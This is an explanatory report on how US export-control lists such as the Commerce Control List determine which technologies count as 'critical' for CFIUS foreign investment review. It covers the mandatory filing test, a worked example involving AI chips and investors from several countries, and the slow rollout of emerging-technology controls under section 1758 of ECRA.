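# How US export-control lists decide which technologies are "critical" for foreign investment review

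## CFIUS, export controls and the two laws of 2018

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and its members are the heads of federal departments and offices. Some of its powers, and some of investors' duties to report deals to it, depend on whether the US business works with "critical technologies". CFIUS regulations define these by referring to lists that other agencies maintain, mostly to control exports, rather than to a list of its own. The most important for commercial technology is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. A change to an export rule can therefore change which deals investors must report to CFIUS, even if CFIUS's own regulations stay the same.

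The link between export controls and foreign investment review took its present form in August 2018, when Congress passed two laws together. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) widened CFIUS's powers. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave BIS's controls a permanent legal basis and required the government to look for important technologies that no list yet covered.

### What CFIUS is and what it can do

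President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces the committee's later growth to specific worries about foreign buyers. In 1988, amid concern over Japanese purchases of US defense-related firms, Congress wrote the review process into law and gave the President power to block foreign acquisitions. In 2007, after a dispute over a United Arab Emirates firm's plan to buy commercial operations at six US ports, Congress established the committee itself in law.

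CFIUS has nine members: the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice departments, the US Trade Representative, and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote. CFIUS therefore includes the departments that run export controls.

A review usually begins when the investor and the US business tell CFIUS about their deal. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which opens a 45-day review and, if concerns remain, a 45-day investigation. According to CFIUS, it can then clear the deal, which gives the parties a "safe harbor" from later review except in limited circumstances. It can also negotiate or impose conditions that reduce the risk, or refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide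 and who alone can prohibit the deal. Safe harbor is the main reason to file when no rule requires it, because CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time, even years after closing.

Prohibitions are rare. In 2025 CFIUS reviewed 347 filings, of which 207 were full notices. It adopted risk-reducing measures for 25 of those notices, and in seven cases the parties gave up the deal over concerns that they and CFIUS could not resolve. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990, and the government ultimately did not enforce two of those orders. Four of the 11 involved semiconductor companies.

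CFIUS can impose conditions or refer a case only if other laws do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the risk. Export-control law may provide that authority. If a license requirement would already keep sensitive know-how from the investor, CFIUS has less reason to act.

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review only deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control did not require a majority of the shares. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008) give the example of an investor who buys nine percent of the voting shares along with the right to decide important matters, a purchase CFIUS could review. But CFIUS could not review a deal that gave the investor influence but not control, however sensitive the technology, and filing was voluntary.

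### How export controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad without government permission, usually a license. The State Department licenses weapons and other military items, which appear on the US Munitions List. BIS mainly handles "dual-use" items, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A machine, its software and the know-how for building it can have separate entries on the list.

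Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A001, which covers certain semiconductors, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories, and the A stands for equipment and components (software is D and technology is E). The last three digits fall between 000 and 099, the range BIS uses for items it controls for national security. Other ranges mark other "reasons for control", such as missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation, and chemical and biological weapons. One entry can have several reasons for control.

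An item's reasons for control determine which countries an exporter needs a license to ship it to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. The BIS guide *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* gives the example of a $10,000 item being shipped to Chad under a sample entry called 2A000. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, so the exporter needs a license for national security reasons. One possible exception covers only shipments worth up to $5,000, so it does not apply, and the exporter would have to check the terms of another.

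An item can be on the list and still need no license for a given country. Some recipients and intended uses can also trigger a license requirement that the chart does not show. CFIUS's filing rule for critical technologies depends on both whether an item is listed and whether it needs a license.

Companies normally classify their own products or ask the manufacturer for the code, though they can request an official ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Many products match no entry on the control list. Those still subject to BIS's regulations fall into a "basket" category called EAR99. EAR99 items seldom need a license. The exceptions are mainly exports to embargoed countries, to recipients on government watchlists, or for prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations do not cover published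 information and software, with a few exceptions for encryption.

The law also treats it as an export when a company in the United States discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. The company needs whatever license it would need to send the same material to that person's country. According to *Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. For someone with ties to several foreign countries, BIS generally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

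Under this rule, export controls can apply to foreign investments of the kind CFIUS reviews. If a foreign investor takes a board seat at a California company and reads its controlled designs at the company's office, the investor has received an export, just as if the company had mailed the designs abroad. Export-control law therefore already covered transfers of listed technology to foreign persons through investment.

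### How CFIUS defined "critical technologies" before and after FIRRMA

CFIUS had been borrowing these lists for about a decade before FIRRMA. Its regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), which had been in force since December 2008, defined critical technologies in four paragraphs:

- military goods and services on the US Munitions List;
- items on the Commerce Control List that the United States controls under agreements with other countries (for reasons of national security, missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation, or chemical and biological weapons), or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening;
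- nuclear equipment, material and technology under two separate sets of federal rules;
- "select agents and toxins", meaning dangerous pathogens and poisons, which come from biosafety rules and are the one part of the definition without an export list behind it.

The second paragraph did not cover the whole Commerce Control List. An item that BIS controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, for example, had an ECCN but was not a critical technology. The definition also excluded EAR99 items.

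This definition had relatively little effect at the time. Congress wanted CFIUS's annual reports to analyze foreign investment and critical technologies, but a company deciding whether to file did not need to know whether its products met the definition. Filing was voluntary, and CFIUS's jurisdiction depended on whether a foreign investor could gain control of a US business.

FIRRMA kept the export-control lists that CFIUS already used to define critical technologies. The House Financial Services Committee's report on the bill, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), described the definition as codifying CFIUS's existing regulations, with one addition. The old definition had five classes, counting the two sets of nuclear rules separately as the current regulation does. FIRRMA added a sixth, the "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under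 section 1758 of ECRA.

The larger change was that more now depended on the definition of critical technologies. CFIUS can now review some investments that give the investor no control, such as a minority stake with access to technical information, if the business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties to some critical-technology investments must file with CFIUS before closing. The first version of this requirement took effect on November 10, 2018, under a pilot program that the U.S. Department of the Treasury ran before it wrote permanent rules.

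### Why Congress passed the two laws together

Both laws were mainly a response to concerns about China. The House committee pointed to China's policy of merging civilian and military industry, and argued that even modest transfers of technology might together narrow or erase the US lead in fields such as microchips, biotechnology, artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Some of the technology in these fields was too new to be on any export-control list. A foreign company could therefore acquire it without a license, and CFIUS could not review the deal if it was a minority investment or an overseas joint venture.

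The first version of FIRRMA, from November 2017, would have let CFIUS review joint ventures in which a US company contributed intellectual property and related support to a foreign partner, even if no foreigner was investing in the United States. The proposal met strong resistance. Rod Hunter, a former National Security Council official, told the House committee that export controls should be the principal tool for stopping the loss of critical technology, and that CFIUS would be an "ineffective substitute". He also warned of a parallel export-control system that would push research abroad. The committee agreed, and added that the extra cases would have overwhelmed CFIUS.

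A more technical objection seems more decisive. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a consensus emerged over many hearings that the proposal would control both too much and too little. It would have caught many harmless joint ventures but missed the same technology when a company transferred it another way, such as by selling it. If the danger is that a foreign military could acquire a technique, the legal form of the deal should not matter.

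Congress therefore dropped the proposal and put the task into export-control law. The two acts became law on August 13, 2018, as parts of the annual defense authorization act. ECRA's statement of policy describes export controls as "a critical element" of the policies behind foreign-investment law. It calls for a regular process to identify emerging critical technologies and regulate their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". Section 1758 sets out that process. Several departments take part, and Commerce leads in practice.

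As Akin Gump pointed out, BIS could already control unlisted technology on its own initiative before ECRA, and in 2012 it had created a temporary class of ECCNs for such cases. ECRA required BIS to use this power, and under FIRRMA, whatever BIS controlled as a result would also count as critical for CFIUS.

The House version of FIRRMA would have limited the new power over minority stakes to investors from "countries of special concern", such as China and Russia. As enacted, the power covers investors from most countries, though certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from some rules.

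### What CFIUS gains and loses by borrowing a list

The most practical advantage is certainty. A company and its investors can look up an entry, compare it with the product, and work out before closing whether they have to file. *The Bright Line Gets Brighter*, a legal article on Mondaq, calls the definition a "bright line" for this reason. The answer is less certain when an entry is imprecise, and classifying a complicated product can take real technical work, but without the lists companies would have to guess what a committee that meets in private might consider critical. The House committee also feared that officials free to demand filings from whole industries would drift into industrial policy with no real connection to security.

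Borrowing the export-control lists also saves CFIUS from duplicating expertise. Export-control officials routinely judge whether a technology matters to a foreign military and whether other countries already sell it. The House committee said that CFIUS had no experience of assessing outbound transfers of technology. With a single list, the government applies the same judgment to a technology whether a foreign company buys the product, hires the engineer or invests in the firm.

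CFIUS's filing rule can be no more current than the export-control lists it relies on. If a start-up invents something with clear military uses that no list entry describes, the invention does not trigger a filing requirement for a private foreign investor who takes a minority stake. Unless the start-up also handles critical infrastructure or sensitive data, CFIUS generally cannot review the stake. It can still review any deal that could give a foreign person control, whatever the technology, and can open the case itself if nobody files. The gap is therefore widest for minority investments, which FIRRMA was supposed to bring under review.

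Using one list for both export controls and investment review has a less obvious drawback, which is that the caution suited to export licensing carries over to investment review. Commerce cannot use section 1758 to mark a technology as worth CFIUS's attention without also controlling its export. ECRA's policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and to prefer controls that other countries share, since a ban by one country does little if buyers can go elsewhere. Those are good reasons to hesitate before requiring licenses for sales abroad, but much weaker reasons to hesitate before asking an investor to fill in a short form (the House committee had about five pages in mind). In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed how Commerce's role in identifying emerging technologies affects CFIUS reviews as an open question for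 Congress.

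## Deciding whether a technology is critical and whether an investment must be filed

A foreign investor and a US business can usually work out for themselves whether they must report a deal to CFIUS. They check what the business does with each item it handles, whether the item falls in one of six classes of critical technology, and whether the business would need a license to export it to that investor. If the business would need a license and no exemption applies, they must file at least 30 days before closing. Whether a deal with the same US company must be filed can depend on whether the buyer is in London or Shanghai.

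### What depends on the definition

The duty to file is narrower than CFIUS's power to review. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control, so for those deals the definition of critical technologies affects only whether the parties must file. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls*, CFIUS has found control where an investor acquired as little as 15% of the shares and one board seat.

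For stakes that fall short of control, the definition can decide whether CFIUS has any power at all. Under the regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a non-controlling stake in a critical-technology business if the investor gets any of the following:

- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director;
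- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, other than by voting its shares.

The stake has no minimum size. In one example in the regulations, CFIUS can review a 4% stake that comes with the right to observe board meetings. It cannot review a passive stake that comes with no such rights.

### Does the business make the item or only use it?

The filing duty applies to a US business that "produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates, or develops" a critical technology. Buying or using one is not enough. The definition gives the example of a manufacturer that buys components, one of which is a critical technology, and builds them into a product that is not. The manufacturer checks only that the component fits, which does not count as testing it, so the manufacturer is not a critical-technology business.

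By the same reasoning, an AI developer that fills a data center with controlled chips does not count as their producer. Designing such chips is enough to make it a critical-technology business, even if a contract factory abroad makes them. A pause in production does not change a company's status either. In another of the regulation's examples, a company still counts after six months without making the item because it has kept the equipment and know-how to do so.

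### Is the item in one of the six classes?

*Critical technologies*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), contains the current definition. It keeps the five classes that CFIUS used before FIRRMA: Munitions List items, Commerce Control List items controlled for certain reasons (such as national security or regional stability), two classes of nuclear items, and select agents and toxins. It adds a sixth class, the emerging and foundational technologies that Commerce controls under section 1758.

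A company that does not work with weapons, nuclear technology or dangerous pathogens will mostly need to check the Commerce Control List. Once it finds the right entry, it must also check the reasons for control, because only some reasons make a technology critical. One qualifying reason is enough. The law firm Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* lists entries that BIS had recently added or changed, and marks the reasons that make each one critical. For example, BIS controls gallium oxide and diamond substrates for advanced semiconductors for both national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Only the national security control makes them critical, because anti-terrorism is not a qualifying reason.

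Regional stability is the most important reason for control for AI chips because BIS uses it for ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips. The definition of critical technologies explicitly includes items controlled for regional stability, so a chip under 3A090 is critical without any finding that it is "emerging" or "foundational". Section 1758 adds emerging and foundational technologies to the definition, but items in the other five classes do not have to meet its criteria.

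This gives BIS more freedom than the sixth class alone does. It can impose a regional stability control without other countries' agreement or the section 1758 process, and the item becomes critical for CFIUS as soon as the control takes effect. BIS did this for software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, which Linklaters lists with regional stability as its only reason for control.

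### Would exporting the item to this investor need a license?

The remaining part of the test is hypothetical. The parties imagine that the US business is exporting its critical technology to the investor, and check whether it would need a "US regulatory authorization". The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines this as any of four kinds of permission:

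- a license or other approval from the State Department for military items;
- a license from the Commerce Department under BIS's regulations;
- an authorization from the Energy Department for assistance to foreign nuclear activities, apart from one general authorization;
- a specific license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

None of the four permissions comes from the biosafety rules that define select agents and toxins. A company that works with a listed pathogen is a critical-technology business, but its investors must file under this test only if exporting the pathogen would require one of those permissions.

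The parties determine an investor's country by principal place of business for a company and by nationality for an individual. They also treat the investor as the item's end user, so a license requirement that applies to a particular recipient can trigger a filing even if exports to that recipient's country normally need no license.

The parties must also check whether exports to anyone who holds 25% or more of the votes in the investor, directly or indirectly, would need a license. In one of the regulation's examples, a company from "Country F" buys a US manufacturer. Exports to Country F need no license, but exports to "Country G" do, and a Country G national owns 25% of the buyer, so the parties have to file. The Treasury Department refused a commenter's request to raise the threshold to 50% because holders below that level could still have significant influence over the US business.

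The regulation in FindLaw's *Voting interest for purposes of critical technology mandatory declarations* treats a parent's interest in its subsidiary as 100% when calculating indirect holdings. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch company, which owns 30% of the investor. The Chinese company's indirect interest is 30%, which is enough to count, rather than 18% (60% of 30%), which would be below the threshold. Related investors, and bodies that belong to the same foreign state, must add their holdings together. For a fund run by a general partner, only holders of 25% or more of the general partner count, so a limited partner that supplies 40% of the fund's money does not count on that basis alone.

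**Which license exceptions help.** BIS's regulations contain many license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without a license if certain conditions hold. The parties must ignore nearly all of them. Only three can remove the duty to file:

- the exception for certain unrestricted technology and software (15 CFR 740.13);
- the main part of the encryption exception (740.17(b));
- part of the "strategic trade authorization" for exports to close US partners (740.20(c)(1)).

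The three exceptions remove the filing requirement only if every critical technology and every person in the test qualifies for at least one of them. If the business could export the item under some other exception, the parties still have to file. They must also ignore all exemptions from State Department licensing. Since the State Department requires licenses for almost every destination, a US company that makes anything on the Munitions List should expect a filing for almost any foreign investor who is not exempt.

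"Excepted investors" from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom do not have to file under this test. CFIUS also has no jurisdiction over their investments that don't give them control, but it can still review those that do. A company based in one of the four countries is an excepted investor only if its directors and owners also meet certain conditions.

The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* lists several other exemptions. One covers investment funds whose general partner is American or under exclusively American control, as long as any foreign limited partners on the fund's committees have no control over the fund and no access to technical information. If a foreign limited partner gets the US company's technical information, that partner's indirect investment can require a filing even though the fund's own investment does not. Another covers investors that hold their stake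 through a company with a security clearance and a government-approved agreement to limit foreign influence.

Investors with state backing have a separate duty to file. It applies when a foreign person acquires 25% or more of the votes in a business that works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, and a single foreign government holds 49% or more of that foreign person. These investors must file whether or not an export would need a license.

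### The date, the deadline and the penalty

Export-control lists can change between signing and closing, so the parties judge whether an item is a critical technology on the earliest of several dates. For a private deal, this is usually the day they sign a binding agreement. If the government lists the item a week later, they do not have to file under this test, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. The Treasury Department added this provision after a commenter pointed out that export-control changes can take effect immediately. The provision fixes the date only for deciding whether an item is critical, and does not expressly cover changes to the license requirement for an item already on the list.

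The parties must file either a short declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before closing. They can close sooner if CFIUS tells them in writing that it has finished, or that it cannot reach a decision on the declaration alone. The maximum civil penalty for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Before a rule change in December 2024, the dollar figure was $250,000.

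### Why Treasury replaced industry codes with the license test

The first mandatory filings, under a pilot program that began in November 2018, depended on industry rather than on licenses. The parties had to file if the critical technology had a link to any of 27 industries, such as semiconductor manufacturing. Treasury identified these industries by the codes that statistical agencies use to classify businesses. The filing deadline was 45 days before closing. By the end of 2019, CFIUS had received 114 declarations under the program, 94 of them that year.

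The permanent rules that took effect in February 2020 kept the industry codes, but McCarter & English's *CFIUS Final Rule Weds Declaration Requirements for Critical Technology Transactions* (2020) notes that Treasury already expected to revise the requirement. The license test replaced the codes on October 15, 2020. Treasury argued that companies with critical technologies already knew, or should have known, how export controls applied to their products, and that they regularly checked this when considering a foreign investment.

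The license test also seems better suited to the purpose, because an industry code describes a company's market, not whether the government objects to a particular investor having the technology. The new test is broader in one respect, though, since it applies to critical technologies in every industry. The current regulation still contains examples from before the change. In one, the parties need not file because the US company did not design its product for a listed industry, which is no longer a valid reason.

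### A worked example

Suppose a foreign company buys 10% of a US business and gets one board seat, without any further rights that would give it control. The investor is privately owned, and none of its shareholders from other countries has 25% or more. The US business designs AI chips that fall under ECCN 3A090. It has no critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For a deal that the parties sign in December 2026, the results are as follows:

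| Investor | Can CFIUS review the stake? | Would exporting the chips to the investor need a license? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, excepted investor | No | Irrelevant | No |
| British, not an excepted investor | Yes | No | No |
| Malaysian | Yes | Yes, under the November 2026 rule | Yes |
| Chinese | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before November 2026, it was less clear whether a British company that is not an excepted investor had to file. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the requirement stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. The CFIUS test depends on whether BIS's regulations require a license, so on a literal reading, the British investor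 may have had to file in the meantime.

The same BIS rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, determines the Malaysian result. It requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers related software and technology. The requirement excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, so it would still apply to an independent Malaysian company. If BIS had simply returned to its older country lists, which did not include Malaysia for these chips, the parties would not have had to file.

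A Malaysian deal signed before November 19 but not yet closed by then is harder to assess. The chips were already a critical technology at signing, but the CFIUS regulation does not settle whether a later license requirement counts, so filing is the safer choice. If closing was less than 30 days away when the BIS rule took effect, the parties would have had to delay closing to meet the filing deadline.

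The Chinese investor has to file even though BIS began reviewing license applications for some chips case by case in January 2026. The change may improve an exporter's chance of getting a license, but the CFIUS test depends only on whether the exporter needs one. The investor would also have to file if it invested through a subsidiary in London. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports BIS guidance that the license requirement applies to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are.

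Now suppose the US business develops a large language model and has no listed product. CFIUS cannot review the 10% stake, and nobody has to file, whether the investor is British, Malaysian or Chinese. Not all AI is critical technology, although people often assume it is. The control list had an entry for the weights of certain advanced models, but the November 2026 rule deleted it.

CFIUS could still review the deal on other grounds. It could do so if the investor gained control, whatever the investor's nationality. If the developer held sensitive personal data, such as health information on more than a million users, CFIUS could review the 10% stake unless the buyer was an excepted investor. The parties would still not have to file under the license test, which applies only to businesses with critical technologies.

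### Encryption and late classification

Software companies can also make the opposite mistake and assume that they have nothing on the list. Many products contain encryption, and BIS controls some of it for national security reasons, which makes those products critical technologies even if encryption is a minor feature. (Mass-market software often falls under a less strict entry with only anti-terrorism controls, and so is not critical.)

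The encryption exception often removes the duty to file, but only after the company meets its conditions. The company can classify some items itself, but for others it must send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days. The Treasury Department requires these steps for the CFIUS exemption even if the company never exports anything, but it does not require the twice-yearly reports that some exporters must send BIS.

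Even then, the exception removes only the duty to file. The company still produces a critical technology, so CFIUS can review a small stake that comes with a board seat. CFIUS could therefore review such a stake in the language-model developer from the example because its software contains encryption, even though its model is not on any list.

A company that leaves classification until the end of a deal may have to postpone closing or risk a penalty. For example, if it discovers 20 days before closing that its encryption product needs a BIS classification request, it has already missed the CFIUS filing deadline, and the 30-day wait for the exception will not end before closing.

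## How Commerce is to identify emerging technologies, and the 2018 notice that listed AI

The language model in the worked example was not a critical technology because no list described it. In Section 1758 of ECRA, Congress set out a procedure for finding and filling such gaps. BIS began the public part of that work in November 2018 with a notice that named artificial intelligence as one of 14 fields under study but imposed no controls. By 2021, critics argued that slow progress had made CFIUS's job harder, while many companies and researchers thought BIS was right to be cautious.

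### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4817, requires the President to set up and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and are not already in one of the five older classes of critical technologies.

The agencies that identify emerging technologies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, advice from Commerce's committees of outside experts, and information from CFIUS's own cases. CFIUS can therefore influence the definition of critical technologies it must apply. If it often saw foreign investors buying into a type of company whose technology no list covered, it could report this as a reason for a new control.

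The agencies must also take into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- how a control might affect its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread to other countries.

Any of these can be a reason not to impose a control. The law does not specify how much weight to give them against a threat to national security.

The process must include a period for public comment. Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce has to control it but can largely choose how strictly. It must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. This covers China, because US law has restricted military sales to China since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Even this minimum control would make a technology critical for CFIUS, and Chinese investors who bought a stake with a board seat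 would generally have to file.

Commerce may not use section 1758 to control informational materials, such as publications and films. It does not have to require licenses for several ordinary kinds of business, such as selling a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers, or contributing to a technical standard. It can also write further exceptions into its regulations.

The State Department must propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regimes, which are groups of countries that agree on common control lists. If a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the control does not lapse automatically, and the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it without the other countries. Reaching an agreement could easily take longer than three years. The researcher Sam Weiss Evans told BIS that up to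 four years can pass between identifying a technology and harmonizing controls internationally. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, Evans (2019) therefore recommended defining only "the narrowest band of technology" that other countries would not have by then.

Commerce must report on its actions to CFIUS and to Congress at least every 180 days. But the law sets no deadline for identifying the first technology, and it does not define "emerging" or "foundational". It also does not require a separate list of these technologies, although some of BIS's critics later wrote as if it did.

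### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) appeared on November 19. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for comments before it has drafted a rule. Its 14 categories ranged from biotechnology and quantum computing to 3D printing, logistics and hypersonic flight. Under "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology" it gave 11 examples, which were very different in kind:

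- four general methods, namely neural networks (the basis of most modern AI), reinforcement learning, expert systems, and algorithms modeled on evolution;
- five kinds of task, namely recognizing images, processing speech and other sound, natural language processing, planning, and manipulating audio or video (as in deepfakes);
- the chipsets and cloud technologies that AI runs on.

BIS wanted to find out whether the listed categories contained specific technologies essential to national security, for example because they had uses in weapons or intelligence collection. It did not propose to control whole categories.

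BIS asked how to define emerging technology, what criteria and sources to use, and whether it had missed any categories. It also asked how advanced the technologies were in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect US leadership, and whether a technology's maturity should matter. The notice did not change any license requirements or add any critical technologies, so the filing duties of an investor in a speech-recognition company stayed the same.

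The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want to extend its powers to anything outside its existing regulations, such as "fundamental research", which broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It also did not intend to use the notice to change controls on technology already on the list. After requests for more time, BIS moved the comment deadline from December 19, 2018, to January 10, 2019.

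### What companies and researchers told BIS

BIS received 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A common complaint was that the categories were too broad. The Internet Association's *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), submitted on behalf of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and other companies, pointed out that many of the AI examples were already in commercial use around the world. Some were not new. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2019) noted that companies had been using expert systems for almost 40 years, and that parts of natural language processing went back to the 1950s. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) wanted BIS to leave out AI and machine learning altogether.

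The Internet Association proposed a much narrower definition. A technology would count as emerging only if companies needed it to develop something that gave the United States a specific military advantage, and only if it was not available abroad. Few of BIS's 11 AI examples, as worded, could have met that standard. The association also wanted BIS to wait to impose any control until there was a clear path to agreement among all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the multilateral regimes. Section 1758, by contrast, allows the United States to act first and seek agreement afterwards.

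Many responses were about foreign staff. Under the rule on disclosures to foreign nationals, a company might need a license before a foreign employee could do their job. Schwarber (2019), in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, reported that physics and optics societies considered foreign researchers, including those from China, vital to US work on quantum technology. Venture capitalists warned of a heavy burden on start-ups that recruit abroad.

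This objection is strong because even the minimum control would affect Chinese engineers working in California. But BIS could have written an exception for employees, as the Internet Association requested. That exception would not necessarily have weakened CFIUS's filing rule, which applies regardless of nearly all license exceptions.

Universities welcomed the promise to leave fundamental research alone, but Jason Matheny, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, told BIS that many AI researchers also share code and data in ways that fall outside the legal definition of fundamental research. Matheny (2019) expected restrictions on this sharing to alienate researchers the government needed.

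His letter was unusually specific about which parts of AI the government could usefully control. He thought software was a poor target because it is easy to copy or steal, and because legally describing all the algorithms, model weights and datasets involved would be impractical. He also advised against controlling AI chips at that time. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own, and the machine became the fastest in the world. He considered chipmaking equipment a better target. US, Japanese and Dutch firms made more than 90% of it, and a single set of the latest lithography machines cost $120 million.

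The supercomputer example shows that China could replace one processor in one prestigious project, but not that it could supply a whole industry with AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later argued that China could not produce advanced semiconductors without help from a small group of democracies. BIS eventually controlled AI chips despite Matheny's advice, and for a time also controlled certain model weights.

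Some respondents wanted more protection. The think tank CSIS, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, described the existing system as too close to its Cold War roots. CSIS thought the government should ask whether it wanted China to have a technology, and whether trying to prevent this would do more harm than good to US capabilities. It was less interested in the precise technical thresholds that the control lists depend on.

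### From the notice to the change of terms in 2022

Progress after the comment period was slow. Under ECRA, one of Commerce's advisory committees was to identify technologies that might develop over the next five or ten years and meet at least every 120 days. Commerce began recruiting new members in August 2018 and chose 19 people from industry and universities. According to Rafaelof, the committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after ECRA became law.

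Eric Hirschhorn, who had run BIS until 2017, explained some of the difficulty at a July 2019 Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). He said it is hard to describe a technology precisely enough for a regulation until people start using it in fairly specific ways. He also said BIS was "one deep", so if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke a leg, a chemist could not take over. He put BIS's budget at around $114 million and thought it needed at least $130 million.

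There may also have been political reasons. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy summarized an October 2019 *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was divided over which technologies the United States could share with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. Its *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) named no particular fields. BIS asked how to define such technologies and said it would look at items including those it controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons and those classed as EAR99. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies generally leaves out both groups, so the review could have extended filing duties to many established products.

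Hirschhorn had already told the Senate committee that it might be too late to control foundational technologies, because they are by definition in wide use and are typically available outside the United States. BIS received 54 comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) wanted BIS to restrict particular uses and users, either in addition to listing technologies or instead of it.

Microsoft (2020) made a similar argument in a joint proposal with OpenAI. It noted that the same facial recognition software can find a missing child or an oppressed dissident. A control based on technical performance would treat both uses alike. The companies suggested building checks into the technology to verify users and block prohibited uses. Such checks might help with exports, but an investor deciding whether to file with CFIUS would still need a list.

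In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies and said it would call anything it identified under the law a "Section 1758 technology". Its *Commerce Control List* (2022) explained that sorting technologies into the two groups "has sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". The same technology can improve existing production at one company while it is still in development at others.

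The four marine toxins covered by the rule that BIS was proposing at the time were also hard to classify as either "emerging" or "foundational". They occur naturally, but new methods had made them easier to produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) noted that there was no legal difference between the two terms. CFIUS treats technologies in either group as critical, so the new name, "Section 1758 technologies", did not affect investors.

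Some of the delay seems to have been avoidable. Congress had not asked BIS to define either term, and BIS had already adopted some controls under section 1758 without definitions.

### Did the delay hamper CFIUS?

Rafaelof makes the fullest case against BIS in her 2021 report, which the Commission did not necessarily endorse. She wrote that almost three years after Congress passed the law, the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities." BIS had not finished a list of emerging technologies and had made even less progress on foundational ones. Meanwhile, companies could still export technologies that BIS might later restrict. BIS did not propose a control on software related to gene editing until November 2020, two years after its first notice, and still had not adopted it.

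She argued that this also hampered CFIUS. Without a complete list, nobody could say how many deals CFIUS should have seen. She cited CSET research that US AI start-ups had attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, not counting undisclosed funding. She thought clear definitions would probably have required filings for some of those deals.

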